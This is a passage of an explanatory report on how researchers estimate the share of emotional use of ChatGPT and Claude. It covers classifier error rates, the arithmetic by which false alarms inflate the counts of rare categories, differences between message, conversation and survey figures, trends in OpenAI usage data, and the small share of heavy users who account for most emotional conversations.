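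In the design of Chatterji and colleagues, Lena has an even chance of getting an emotional label. The study doesn't try to describe individuals, and this would be a poor way to do it. But if a thousand people had the same conversation as Lena, about 500 of the sampled messages would be about relationships and personal reflection, which matches the true share of one half.

Small changes to the conversation affect the designs differently. If Lena had started with her sleepless nights and asked for reassurance, the three models of Zhan and colleagues would probably have voted yes, but most other results would have stayed the same. If she had asked for nine more revisions of the email, only three of her fifteen messages would have been about her feelings or the conflict, so her chance of an emotional label from Chatterji and colleagues would have fallen from 50% to 20%. Anthropic's first question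 might then have removed the whole conversation as content creation. The conversation would still have counted as sharing a problem under the single-yes rule of Phang and colleagues.

Lena could also have opened a new chat for the email. Anthropic's 2025 method would then treat the chats as two conversations, one affective and one that it would probably discard as content creation. Its 2026 method would keep at most one of the two, and if it kept the one about the email, Lena's request for guidance would not appear in the results.

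## How often is the sorting wrong?

Researchers check a classifier by having people label some of the same conversations and comparing the answers. In most of these checks, people and models agreed on a majority of labels. But because emotional conversations are rare, the count of them depends heavily on how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary conversation for an emotional one. Measuring that error rate takes a much larger check than these, which covered several hundred conversations at most.

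### What the checks found

Anthropic piloted its 2025 definitions and prompts on WildChat, revising them until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. It then checked the final version on conversations users had chosen to share. Three people labelled 11 of these, discussed their disagreements, and then independently labelled 100 conversations. They agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of affective conversation. Agreement on type was probably lowest because a conversation could have several of the seven labels. With 100 conversations, the 84.3% could be off by about seven points in either direction by chance.

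Percentages like these can flatter a classifier when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two people each label 3% of conversations as emotional, completely at random. They will still agree on 94% of them, nearly always because both said "not emotional". Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

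The two random labellers would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Anthropic gives only percentages.

Chatterji and colleagues never saw any user's messages, so they validated their classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat. The human labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the reply. A kappa of 0.13 is barely better than chance, so there is hardly a human standard for satisfaction to compare the model with. The 0.46 covers all topics together. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and at that rate a sample of 149 would contain about three examples, so even perfect agreement on topics would be little evidence of how well the model recognises this topic.

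Phang and colleagues checked each of their classifiers on a small set of internal examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 heavy users of voice mode who spoke mostly English to ChatGPT. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for seeking support, expressing affection and treating the chatbot as human. The comparison is useful evidence because the survey answers don't depend on a model's classification of the text. But the same pattern could appear if the classifiers also wrongly flagged a tenth of everybody's conversations, so the survey supports the ranking of users more than the measured rates.

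Three other studies report agreement in more detail, though for labels that only partly concern emotion. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by purpose, such as schooling, leisure or personal care (which includes mental health). *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) sorted requests for advice by topic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had a model judge whether the chatbot completed the user's task.

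| Study and label | Sample | Agreement between two people | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daepp and Slaughter, purpose | 756 conversations | 69.8% | 73.8% with one person; κ = 0.74 with the human consensus |
| *How You Ask*, 7 broad topics | 100 prompts | 76%, κ = 0.72 | κ of about 0.61 |
| *How You Ask*, 25 narrow topics | 100 prompts | 73%, κ = 0.70 | 58% and 60%, κ = 0.55 and 0.57 |
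| *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, task completed | 300 conversations | 62%, κ = 0.25 | 52% and 39%, κ = 0.29 and 0.12 |

Daepp and Slaughter argue that the model's closer match with the consensus points to ambiguous conversations rather than a systematic error. That seems plausible, although people and models work from the same text and can make the same mistakes. Emotional qualities may be especially ambiguous. When Zhan and colleagues compared three experts' ratings of supportive replies, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 on whether a reply encouraged the person to say more, but only from 0.25 to 0.58 on whether it validated their emotions.

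We can learn more from reading the disagreements than from the scores. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the classifier was mostly detecting whether the user's task was concrete enough to complete, which a conversation consisting only of "Hi" is not. An emotion classifier could similarly detect feeling words instead of need.

In Anthropic's coverage test, its six categories included 86% of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant. This is not a reliable measure of how many cases the method catches, because Claude supplied both sets of labels. If Claude misses the despair behind a flatly worded message in one set, it will probably miss it in the other, and the test will not count that person as missed. The test also left out everything classified as content creation, so it could not find people wrongly excluded at that step. Some of the remaining 14% is not error, because Anthropic deliberately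 excludes subjects such as dream interpretation.

### Why rare categories are so sensitive to mistakes

The effect of classification mistakes on a count depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the true share of conversations that are emotional. Sensitivity is the share of emotional conversations that the classifier labels as emotional, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unlabelled.

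Suppose 3% of conversations are emotional, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 100,000 conversations, it correctly flags 2,550 of the 3,000 emotional ones. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 97,000, or 1,940 conversations. Only about 57% of the flagged conversations are then emotional, and the measured share is 4.5% instead of the true 3%.

This classifier labels 97.6% of all conversations correctly, but a program that labelled every conversation "not emotional" would be right 97% of the time and would miss every emotional one.

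The next table keeps the same prevalence and sensitivity and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 | Flagged conversations that are truly emotional | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97 | 96% | 2.6% |
| 99.5% | 485 | 84% | 3.0% |
| 98% | 1,940 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 97% | 2,910 | 47% | 5.5% |

At 99.5% specificity, the reported share is almost exactly right because the 485 false alarms roughly offset the 450 emotional conversations that the classifier missed. At 97%, false alarms alone would produce a reported share of about 3%, even if no conversations were emotional.

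If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the count. The observed share consists of the true cases caught plus the false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, (0.0449 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03, which recovers the 3%.

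Anthropic classified 2.9% of its 2025 sample as affective but did not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. If the sensitivity were 85%, the true share would be 3.4% with no false alarms, 2.8% with a specificity of 99.5%, and 1.1% with a specificity of 98%. A specificity of 97% is impossible under this assumption because it would give a negative share. A two-point difference in specificity, from 100% to 98%, therefore changes the estimate about threefold. Removing content creation first probably keeps the false alarm rate down.

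A check on 100 conversations can't narrow this range much. Even if all 100 were ordinary and the classifier made no mistakes, its false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because a classifier with that rate would make no mistakes on 100 ordinary conversations about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take around 600 ordinary conversations with no mistakes.

A more efficient check samples flagged and unflagged conversations separately. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did something similar, taking equal numbers of conversations that the model had labeled completed, partially completed and not completed, because the last group was rare. In this balanced sample, the two people agreed with the model on 52% and 39% of labels. Adjusting for how common each label really was raised the estimates to 72% and 81%, because it gave more weight to the common label, on which people agreed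 with the model more often.

Reading 500 flagged conversations would give a good estimate of what share of them are really emotional use. Finding the emotional conversations that were missed is much harder. In the example with 98% specificity, the 450 missed conversations are spread among 95,510 unflagged ones, so a person would have to read about 1,000 unflagged conversations to find five.

A study of donated chats suggests that false alarms can be a serious problem. In *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's published categories to 202,590 conversations and had people check about 50 from each country. One category, "Expressing", covers messages that neither seek information nor ask the chatbot to do anything. The classifier identified 78% of the conversations that people put in this category, but only 35% of those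 it flagged belonged there.

By the end of the study period, the classifier put roughly a fifth of conversations or more in this category in every country. If the two error rates apply to the whole collection, a measured share of 20% would mean a true share of about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78). This correction is uncertain because, if the 200 or so checked conversations resembled the rest, only about 40 of them were flagged, and the true value of the 35% rate could easily be 20% or 50%. Expressing is also only loosely related to emotional use.

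### Long conversations collect false alarms

If a single yes flags the whole conversation, a false alarm rate of 1% per message would wrongly flag 4.9% of conversations with five messages, 39.5% of those with 50, and 87% of those with 200. These figures come from the formula 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of messages, which assumes that the mistakes are independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since an unusually effusive writer might trigger the classifier repeatedly while most other users never do. That would reduce the share of conversations wrongly flagged.

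This matters most for claims about heavy users, who tend to have longer conversations. In OpenAI and MIT's 28-day experiment, people who spent more time with ChatGPT showed more affective cues, but the extra messages could have caused some of that difference. Phang and colleagues repeated the analysis with their length-adjusted score, which uses a fixed number of messages from each conversation. The overall pattern was similar, though the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

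The adjusted score makes long and short conversations comparable, but it doesn't remove false alarms. With a sample of five messages and the same 1% error rate, ordinary conversations of five or more messages would score about 4.9% on average, regardless of length.

The 3 million conversations from ChatGPT itself are less prone to this problem, because the model classified each one as a whole and the five broad classifiers kept many mistakes from accumulating.

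### What classifiers misread

Other errors, such as those caused by language differences, have more to do with the meaning of the text than the amount of it. Phang and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only English conversations, so their results do not cover conversations in other languages. Daepp and Slaughter used English instructions to classify conversations in many languages. The classifier read the original conversations, while the people who checked its labels read machine translations of the non-English ones. This tests the classifier as the study used it, but if a translation made a desperate message sound calm, the human label could be wrong.

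A category can also fit one country better than another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that OpenAI's broad "Practical Guidance" group does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they let a program group conversations without fixed categories, it found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. The standard categories had placed these conversations in more general groups. A count based on the standard categories could therefore miss emotional conversations on those subjects.

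Irony can make a writer seem more or less distressed than they are. "Kill me now, the printer's jammed again" is probably not a crisis, while "I'm absolutely thriving, as you can tell" may come from someone who is miserable. Even a classifier that follows its instructions can give a misleading label. Anthropic told its sentiment classifier to rate only the feeling expressed and ignore the subject, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. That label is consistent with a measure of tone, but a clinician might find the sentence alarming.

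The sentiment classifier also did worse when the choice was less clear-cut. It matched 92.4% of the labels on film reviews, which were either positive or negative, but 67.6% on tweets, which could also be neutral. The best published result on the tweets was only 73.4%, so the task itself accounts for much of the difficulty.

Excluding fiction keeps invented grief out of the count, but it also leaves out people who can only write about a real loss as a story.

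Distress hidden in a practical question may be the hardest to detect. "What does a lump under the arm usually mean?" could come from a biology student or from someone afraid of having cancer. Even a better model cannot detect a fear the user never expressed, but the user's other conversations might help. Daepp and Slaughter found that their classifier improved substantially when it first received a summary of several conversations by the same user. They were classifying purpose rather than emotion, but knowing that the person had also asked about biopsies and childcare that week would presumably help in detecting distress too.

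Finally, the labels can change when the judging model does. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers' performance depends on the model that runs them. In the example with a prevalence of 3%, a new model whose specificity was 99% instead of 99.5% would raise the reading from 3.0% to 3.5%. Anyone comparing two annual reports might mistake this for a 16% rise in emotional use. Researchers could detect the problem by running both models on the same old conversations, if those had been kept.

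### Checking labels without reading private conversations

The best way to check the sorting would be to have people read a large random sample of real conversations, especially emotional ones. But users would least want strangers to read the emotional ones, so each research team has accepted some loss of accuracy to protect users' privacy.

Phang and colleagues let no human review the conversations from ChatGPT itself, and Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifier on public chats instead. A correction based on public chats assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on private ones, which may be false if people write differently when they know that others could read them. Anthropic's reviewers did read conversations with its own product, but only those that users had shared. Someone who has just told Claude about an affair has little reason to press the feedback button,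 so the conversations that are hardest to label may be the least represented in the sample.

In Daepp and Slaughter's study, two researchers read Copilot conversations after a program had removed names, addresses and contact details. Microsoft's terms of use allowed the research. The researchers then deleted the underlying data and kept only the labels, which protects users but prevents anyone from rechecking a doubtful label or trying a newer model on the same text.

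Donated chats avoid much of this conflict because the donors agreed to let researchers use their histories. Researchers can use them to check the sorting on the kind of private conversation that companies' researchers avoid reading, although donors can hold back whatever embarrasses them most.

### Are the counts good enough for comparison?

Researchers usually defend their classifiers as tools for describing patterns. Phang and colleagues describe their results as "descriptive statistics" rather than a precise account of individual interactions, and Anthropic calls its sentiment classifier a "comparative indicator" for following shifts within a conversation. Both are right not to trust single labels, because if only 57% of flags are correct, a company that sent a worried message to every flagged user would be wrong about nearly half of them.

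A classifier with the same error rate can still show which of two groups has a larger share of emotional conversations. Suppose the true shares are 2% and 4%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% in both groups. It will label 3.7% and 5.3% of conversations as emotional. The order is correct, but the second group's share appears to be about 1.5 times the first's instead of twice. As long as the error rates are equal in both groups, mistakes shrink the difference between them without reversing it.

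*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* studies how the wording of a request affects the reply, and uses topic labels only to account for differences between topics. It argues that some noise in the labels does not threaten its main result. Labels can be less accurate for this purpose than for estimating prevalence, though adjusting for noisy labels still removes only part of the differences between topics.

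The defence fails when the classifier makes more mistakes in one group than in the other, as it may with long and short conversations, or with English and Urdu. In the donated chats, the error rate may also have changed over time. The share of conversations classified as Expressing rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more over three years. But if only 35% of the flagged conversations belonged in the category when the classifier was flagging 20% of them all, it was wrongly flagging about one in seven of the others. With that error rate in the early years, it could not have flagged only a few percent. Either the small human check made the classifier look worse than it is, or wrong flags became more common as people's conversations changed, in which case some of the apparent growth in self-expression comes from classification errors.

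## What share of chatbot use is emotional, and why do the figures differ?

About 2% of the messages people send to ChatGPT are mainly about relationships or personal reflection, yet nearly a third of adults who use generative AI say they have used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Both figures can be right because people who occasionally confide in a chatbot also ask it about many other things. Other estimates fall between these two, and they differ in the units they count, how broadly they define emotional use, and which chatbots and years they cover.

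The figure of nearly a third comes from a study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). The table lists it with the main figures from conversation logs.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What counts | Whose use, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Messages | Main topic is relationships or personal reflection | Adults with individual ChatGPT accounts, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Chatterji and colleagues |
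| 2.9% | Conversations | Affective conversation, from advice to sexual roleplay | Free and Pro users of Claude, April 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 study |
| About 6% | Conversations, after filtering for unique users | Asking what one should do in one's own life | Claude users, March and April 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 study |
| About 15% | Conversations | Seeking life advice | ChatGPT users, reported in November 2026 | Faisal, on an internal OpenAI document |
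| About 7% | Conversations | The part of that 15% about interpersonal problems ("nearly half") | The same | The same |
| Nearly a third | People | Reporting use for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Adults who have used generative AI, published in 2026 | Gawel |
| Almost half | People | The same | Those of them in severe psychological distress | Gawel |

The 15% figure is the newest from conversation logs and the hardest to check, because OpenAI has not published the definition, sample or dates behind it. Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times on 29 November 2026. Within two days, *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (Guyot, 2026) had repeated it in France and *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026) in Italy. All these reports trace back to one document, so the repetition adds no evidence.

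### Messages and people

Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, or 10,000 in all. Thirty of them send a combined 200 emotional messages, and the rest send none. Emotional use then makes up 2% of messages but involves 30% of users. On average, those thirty people each send fewer than seven emotional messages and more than ninety about other things.

The 200 messages could have come from very different numbers of people. If two users had sent all of them, only 2% of users would have sent an emotional message, but if everyone had sent two, the figure would be 100%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a share of messages about how many people are involved, unless researchers also report how the messages are spread among users.

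The share of conversations can vary in the same way. Suppose the 10,000 messages formed 1,000 conversations. If the 200 emotional messages were all in 25 long conversations, 2.5% of conversations would be emotional. If each were in a different conversation, the share would be 20%, assuming one emotional message is enough for a conversation to count.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages show emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a fivefold difference that depends on whether users or messages are counted. The estimates also cover a single week, whereas a survey can count any past use.

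### Narrow and broad definitions

Even within the study by Chatterji and colleagues, the share depends on which label counts as "emotional". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and roleplay, where a request for an AI girlfriend would go, at 0.4%. But 11% of messages fell under "Expressing", the label for messages that don't ask for anything, including a task.

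The 11% is the share of messages labeled Expressing, many of which contain no emotion, so it doesn't measure how often people share their feelings. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes Expressing as a user expressing "views or feelings" without seeking information or action, but the prompt given to the classifier doesn't mention feelings.

The 1.9% may also be too low because the classifier gives each message a single topic, so an emotional message can end up under health, writing or practical advice. According to OpenAI's guide to its public usage data, the instructions ask the model for "the capability the user is clearly interested in", which means a kind of help, such as editing or teaching, rather than the need behind the request. The prompt's examples put a letter to the user's father under personal writing, and a question about whether the chatbot has feelings under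 questions about the model.

Kyle, the Manhattan hedge-fund worker at the centre of Hill's article, runs much of his dating life through ChatGPT and Claude. According to Faisal, he has had them polish his profile on the dating app Hinge, interpret messages from dates, and draft appeals after Hinge banned him. He also uploads transcripts of his dates for Claude to analyse. Under the one-topic rule, the profile would probably count as editing and the appeals as personal writing, while only the messages from dates would clearly count as relationships. Someone counting life advice might include all of them.

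The 1.9% figure may miss emotional needs in messages classified under other topics. Practical guidance (which includes health and self-care) and writing together made up about 56% of messages in the study. If one in a hundred of these had an emotional need behind it, the 1.9% would rise by about half a percentage point. If one in twenty did, it would rise by 2.8 points, more than doubling. Nobody has published the real rate. Some of the 1.9% should arguably be subtracted, too, because not every message under that topic expresses an emotional need.

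Much of the gap between 1.9% and 15% also comes from how broadly the categories are defined. The 15% figure is for "life advice", which presumably covers jobs, money and health as well as relationships. Counting only interpersonal problems lowers it to about 7%, still nearly four times as high as 1.9%.

Counting messages rather than conversations could explain some of the remaining gap. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation. If 7% of conversations concerned interpersonal problems, and the sampled message was labeled as relationships about a quarter of the time, the result would be 1.9%. That is possible, because people like Kyle spend many of their messages on wording. But a quarter seems low for conversations that are mainly about another person, so either "interpersonal problems" is a wider category than the relationships topic, or such conversations have become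 more common since 2025.

### Different chatbots and different years

Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study, or about 0.7% of all the conversations it classified. The internal OpenAI document implies that interpersonal advice makes up about 7% of ChatGPT use, about ten times as much.

People probably do confide more in ChatGPT and work more with Claude, and Anthropic warns that Claude's users do not represent the general population. But the two companies also counted differently. Anthropic counted only requests for guidance on the user's own life, gave each conversation one domain, and filtered for unique users. If the ChatGPT figure has none of these restrictions, it would be higher even if the same people used both chatbots in the same way. Measuring how much of the gap reflects a difference in use would require running one classifier on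 both sets of logs.

The emotional share of chatbot use also depends on how much people use chatbots for other things. OpenAI's public data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, where emotional messages must be very rare. If including them increased the total number of messages by a quarter, an emotional share of 1.9% would fall to about 1.5%, even though people sent just as many emotional messages. Similarly, a person's emotional share falls if they still send ten messages a month about loneliness but start using the chatbot for programming too.

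The mix of subscriptions matters for the same reason. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a low-cost paid plan, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). A sample of only paying users would therefore leave out many personal requests.

The dates in the table span more than two years, during which both the chatbots and their users changed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, programming, maths and data analysis together fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests to ChatGPT. When one use's share shrinks, other uses make up more of the total even if people do no more of them than before.

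### What people report about themselves

Survey respondents decide for themselves whether their chatbot use counts as emotional support. Surveys can therefore capture needs that don't appear in the conversation text, but they also include other kinds of use. The survey Gawel describes counts coping advice and other mental health help along with emotional support. A respondent who asked for breathing exercises might answer yes, while a log study could classify the same request as health information.

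Survey answers can understate or overstate emotional use. People may forget a short emotional conversation or prefer not to admit to it, but they may also remember one intense conversation much better than a hundred questions about cooking. A survey therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many people have ever used a chatbot this way, but a poor estimate of how much of their use is emotional.

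The figure of nearly a third is a share of adults who have used generative AI, so describing it as "a third of people" overstates it. If half the adults in a country had used generative AI, a third of users would be a sixth of all adults. If 80% had, it would be over a quarter. "Generative AI" also includes companion apps, whereas the log figures cover only ChatGPT or Claude, so some of those who said yes may never have confided in a general-purpose chatbot.

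The share also depends heavily on how distressed the respondents are. Almost half of the users in severe psychological distress reported emotional use, so a survey that recruited through clinics or mental health forums would find a much higher share than one that asked ordinary users the same question.

### Did therapy and companionship come first?

A 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article ranked "Therapy and Companionship" as the top use of generative AI. The ranking came from an analysis of posts on online forums such as Reddit and Quora, but journalists and companies have often cited it as though it measured how people spend their time with chatbots.

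David Deming, an economist who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, replied that this was not the case in ChatGPT's data. He pointed out that the ranking relied on forum discussions instead of messages to chatbots, and that the closest category in the logs, relationships and personal reflection, made up only 1.9% of messages.

Deming is right about the method. People post about experiences that surprised or moved them, and they rarely go on Reddit to describe routine uses such as shortening an email. Suppose that 2% of uses are emotional and 20% are edits to a text, but that one in 1,000 emotional uses leads to a post, compared with one in 100,000 edits. Forum readers would then see ten posts about emotional support for every post about editing, although editing is ten times as common. These figures are invented, but the real posting rates would have to be very similar across uses for a count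 of posts to rank them correctly.

His comparison is less exact than it looks, because the *Harvard Business Review* ranking covered generative AI in general, including apps used only for companionship, while the logs come from ChatGPT. The 1.9% also leaves out requests for an AI girlfriend and for tips on stress, both of which belong under therapy and companionship.

Correcting for this would not put therapy and companionship at the top of ChatGPT's list. Editing user-supplied text accounted for 10.6% of messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, and looking up specific information was even more common. For emotional use to reach even 10%, about one in seven of the messages under practical guidance and writing would have to be misclassified emotional requests. The 15% in the internal document doesn't support that ranking either, because most of it concerns something other than relationships,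 and a request for job advice, for example, is not therapy.

Forum posts are decent evidence that emotional conversations with chatbots matter to people, but they can't show what share of use is emotional, as the phrase "top use" suggests they do. A defender of the ranking could still argue that frequency is the wrong test. A person may use a chatbot two hundred times for recipes and once on the night their father dies, and if asked what it had done for them that year, would mention that night.

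### Has the share grown?

The best public data on this question come from OpenAI Signals, a series of usage statistics that the company began publishing after the 2025 study. Version 3.0 appeared on 26 October 2026 and covers July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this version draws on a million messages a month and uses the same prompts as the 2025 study, so the written definitions have not changed.

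However, the public files combine relationships and personal reflection with greetings, small talk, games and roleplay under "self-expression", so outsiders can't tell whether the 1.9% share has changed.

The combined group has probably grown. Rijo went through all 24 spreadsheets and concludes that people use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years earlier. The shares he gives for the other topics also suggest this.

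| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else: seeking information, self-expression, and other or unknown | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The last row, which is 100% minus the other rows, rose by 12.8 points. Much of that rise came from information seeking. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information seeking now makes up about one in five messages, roughly the same share as writing, but has risen by less than earlier data suggested. In the 2025 study, it rose by ten points, from 14% to 24%. If Southern is referring to that rise, at least about three of the 12.8 points must have come from self-expression or from messages the classifier could not place.

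With seeking information at about 21% of requests in September 2026, the same subtraction leaves around 16% for self-expression and unclassified messages together, so self-expression alone must have been lower. Self-expression includes people talking about their lives, as well as greetings such as "hola" and word games.

Sampling error is small at this scale. For a topic that makes up 2% of messages, a random sample of a million would usually be within 0.03 percentage points of the true figure. The first version of Signals, with 100,000 messages a month, would usually have been within 0.09 points. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published shares to protect privacy, but this matters mainly for small groups, such as one topic in one US state.

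A more serious complication is that the mix of ChatGPT users has changed. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of requests in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026, while the share from adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of women's messages and 1% of men's are emotional. The change in gender mix alone would raise the overall emotional share from 1.84% to 2.04%. So even when the definition of "emotional" stays the same, a real rise in the share of emotional messages does not show that anyone has begun to confide more.

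### When a steady share hides growth

Emotional use can also increase while its share of messages stays the same. ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of the 2025 study, and 1.9% of that is about 48 million. If total messages doubled and the share stayed the same, the number of emotional messages would double too.

Individual users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). At that rate, someone who began with 300 messages a month would be sending 450. If 2% of their messages were emotional throughout, their emotional messages would increase from six a month to nine.

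Over the same six months, the number of distinct tasks that people had tried on ChatGPT doubled. OpenAI does not say which tasks they added, so this doesn't show that people move on to personal matters. Still, each month that users stay gives them another chance to bring a personal problem to ChatGPT for the first time. The share of users who have ever done so could therefore rise for years even if the share of messages about personal problems stayed flat.

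### Which figures can be compared over time?

Mixing two versions of the same series can produce a false trend. The 2025 study found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. OpenAI restated the earlier months when it released Signals 3.0, and Rijo notes that the new series does not exactly match the old one. The new figures rise from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Someone who compared the study's 2025 figure with the 2026 figure from Signals would conclude that the share had fallen, but the restated series shows a rise of more than 19 points over the whole period.

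The same mistake would make seeking information appear to fall, from 24% in the study to about one in five in the new release. Comparing the study's 1.9% for personal reflection with any later figure OpenAI might publish would have the same problem, unless OpenAI also restated the figures for the earlier months.

| Comparison | Is it valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression in July 2024 and September 2026, both from Signals 3.0 | Yes, for the whole group | OpenAI used the same prompts and restated the earlier months, though the users changed |
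| The 2025 study and Signals 3.0 | No | The old and new series do not line up |
| 2.9% of Claude conversations in 2025 and 6% in 2026 | No | The later study added decisions about money, health and law, dropped emotional talk without a request for guidance, and filtered for unique users |
| 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 and 15% of conversations in 2026 | No | The unit and the definition both differ, and OpenAI has not published the later definition |
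| A log figure from one year and a survey figure from the next | No | One is a share of use and the other a share of people |
| Two rounds of a survey with the same question | Partly | The group of people who use AI changes between rounds |

Anthropic's figures of 2.9% and, a year later, 6% don't show that emotional use doubled, because the two studies selected different conversations. This comparison is the most likely to mislead, since both figures come from the same company and describe the same chatbot. Anthropic could test whether emotional use rose by running its 2025 prompts on conversations from 2026.

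Repeated surveys can mislead even if the wording stays the same, because the share of AI users who confide in a chatbot can fall while the number who do so rises. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 40 use AI and 14 of those (35%) confide in it. Two years later, 70 use AI and 21 of those (30%) confide in it. The number who confide has risen by half, and a survey that also reported the share of all adults would show the increase, from 14% to 21%.

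## Who accounts for most emotional use, and can logs show whether it helps?

A small group of people accounts for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations with ChatGPT, at least among heavy users of its voice mode, the group OpenAI has studied most closely. Logs show how often these people return and how their wording changes, but not whether the conversations help them. Experiments are better suited to testing that, and those published by autumn 2026 mostly found a brief lift in mood at best and no lasting benefit, though few included people who didn't use a chatbot.

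### A few people with many emotional conversations

Starting in late 2024, Phang and colleagues ranked people each day by how many messages they exchanged in Advanced Voice Mode. They counted anyone who reached the top 1,000 as a heavy user for the rest of the study, and compared these users with a random sample of voice users.

The heavy users' conversations tended to trigger the classifiers more often, and more than twice as often for some cues, such as pet names. But the 4,076 people surveyed from the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority in each group did.

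The differences among the heavy users were much larger. Phang and colleagues kept the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and calculated what share of each person's conversations triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most people had a rate close to zero, often below 1%. The classifiers fired regularly only for the top tenth, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations.

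Suppose 1,000 people each have the same number of conversations. A classifier flags 1% of the conversations from 900 of them and 40% of those from the other 100. Those 100 people account for 82% of the flagged conversations. A tenth of users can therefore account for most flagged conversations even when the other nine-tenths also contribute.

Phang and colleagues sorted users separately for each classifier, so the people who seek support most often may not be the ones who exchange pet names. They also looked for concentration only within a group they had selected for heavy voice use, so the pattern could be stronger or weaker among all ChatGPT users.

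A survey of a broader group also suggests that a small share of people account for most emotional use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, mostly with general-purpose chatbots, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If the remaining 21% did so once a month, the daily users would account for about two-thirds of all occasions.

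### A sample that hides heavy users

Anthropic's 2025 study seems to contradict this. Its sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. Anthropic concludes that a few very active people did not drive its results, but adds that such people may still exist.

The number is low partly because of random sampling. Anthropic does not say what fraction of all conversations it drew, but if it was one in a hundred, someone with thirty affective conversations during the thirteen days would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing in the sample. Those who did appear would have an average of 1.15 conversations in it. The published figure would therefore look the same even if every one of these users had affective conversations with Claude twice a day.

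A sample like this is good for describing the typical conversation. To find heavy users, researchers have to choose people first and then collect all their conversations, as Phang and colleagues did.

### Who has these conversations?

Donated chats give some idea of who talks to ChatGPT about their distress. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each person completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms over the previous two weeks. About a quarter (195 people) scored 10 or more, the threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

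| Share of a person's conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About a problem with another person | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Expressing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., on any subject | 9.7% | 14.2% |

The group with more symptoms also had more months in which mental health came up in over 5% of their conversations, so it was a recurring subject for some of them. But depression is a poor description of who accounts for emotional use. Based on the rates in the table and each group's total number of conversations, people with more symptoms would account for only about 38% of the conversations about mental health, and people below the threshold would account for the rest.

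A language model assigned the topic labels, and Sehgal and colleagues did not validate them. The late-night figures are more reliable because they depend only on timestamps, but late-night use has many possible explanations, including insomnia, shift work and caring for a baby.

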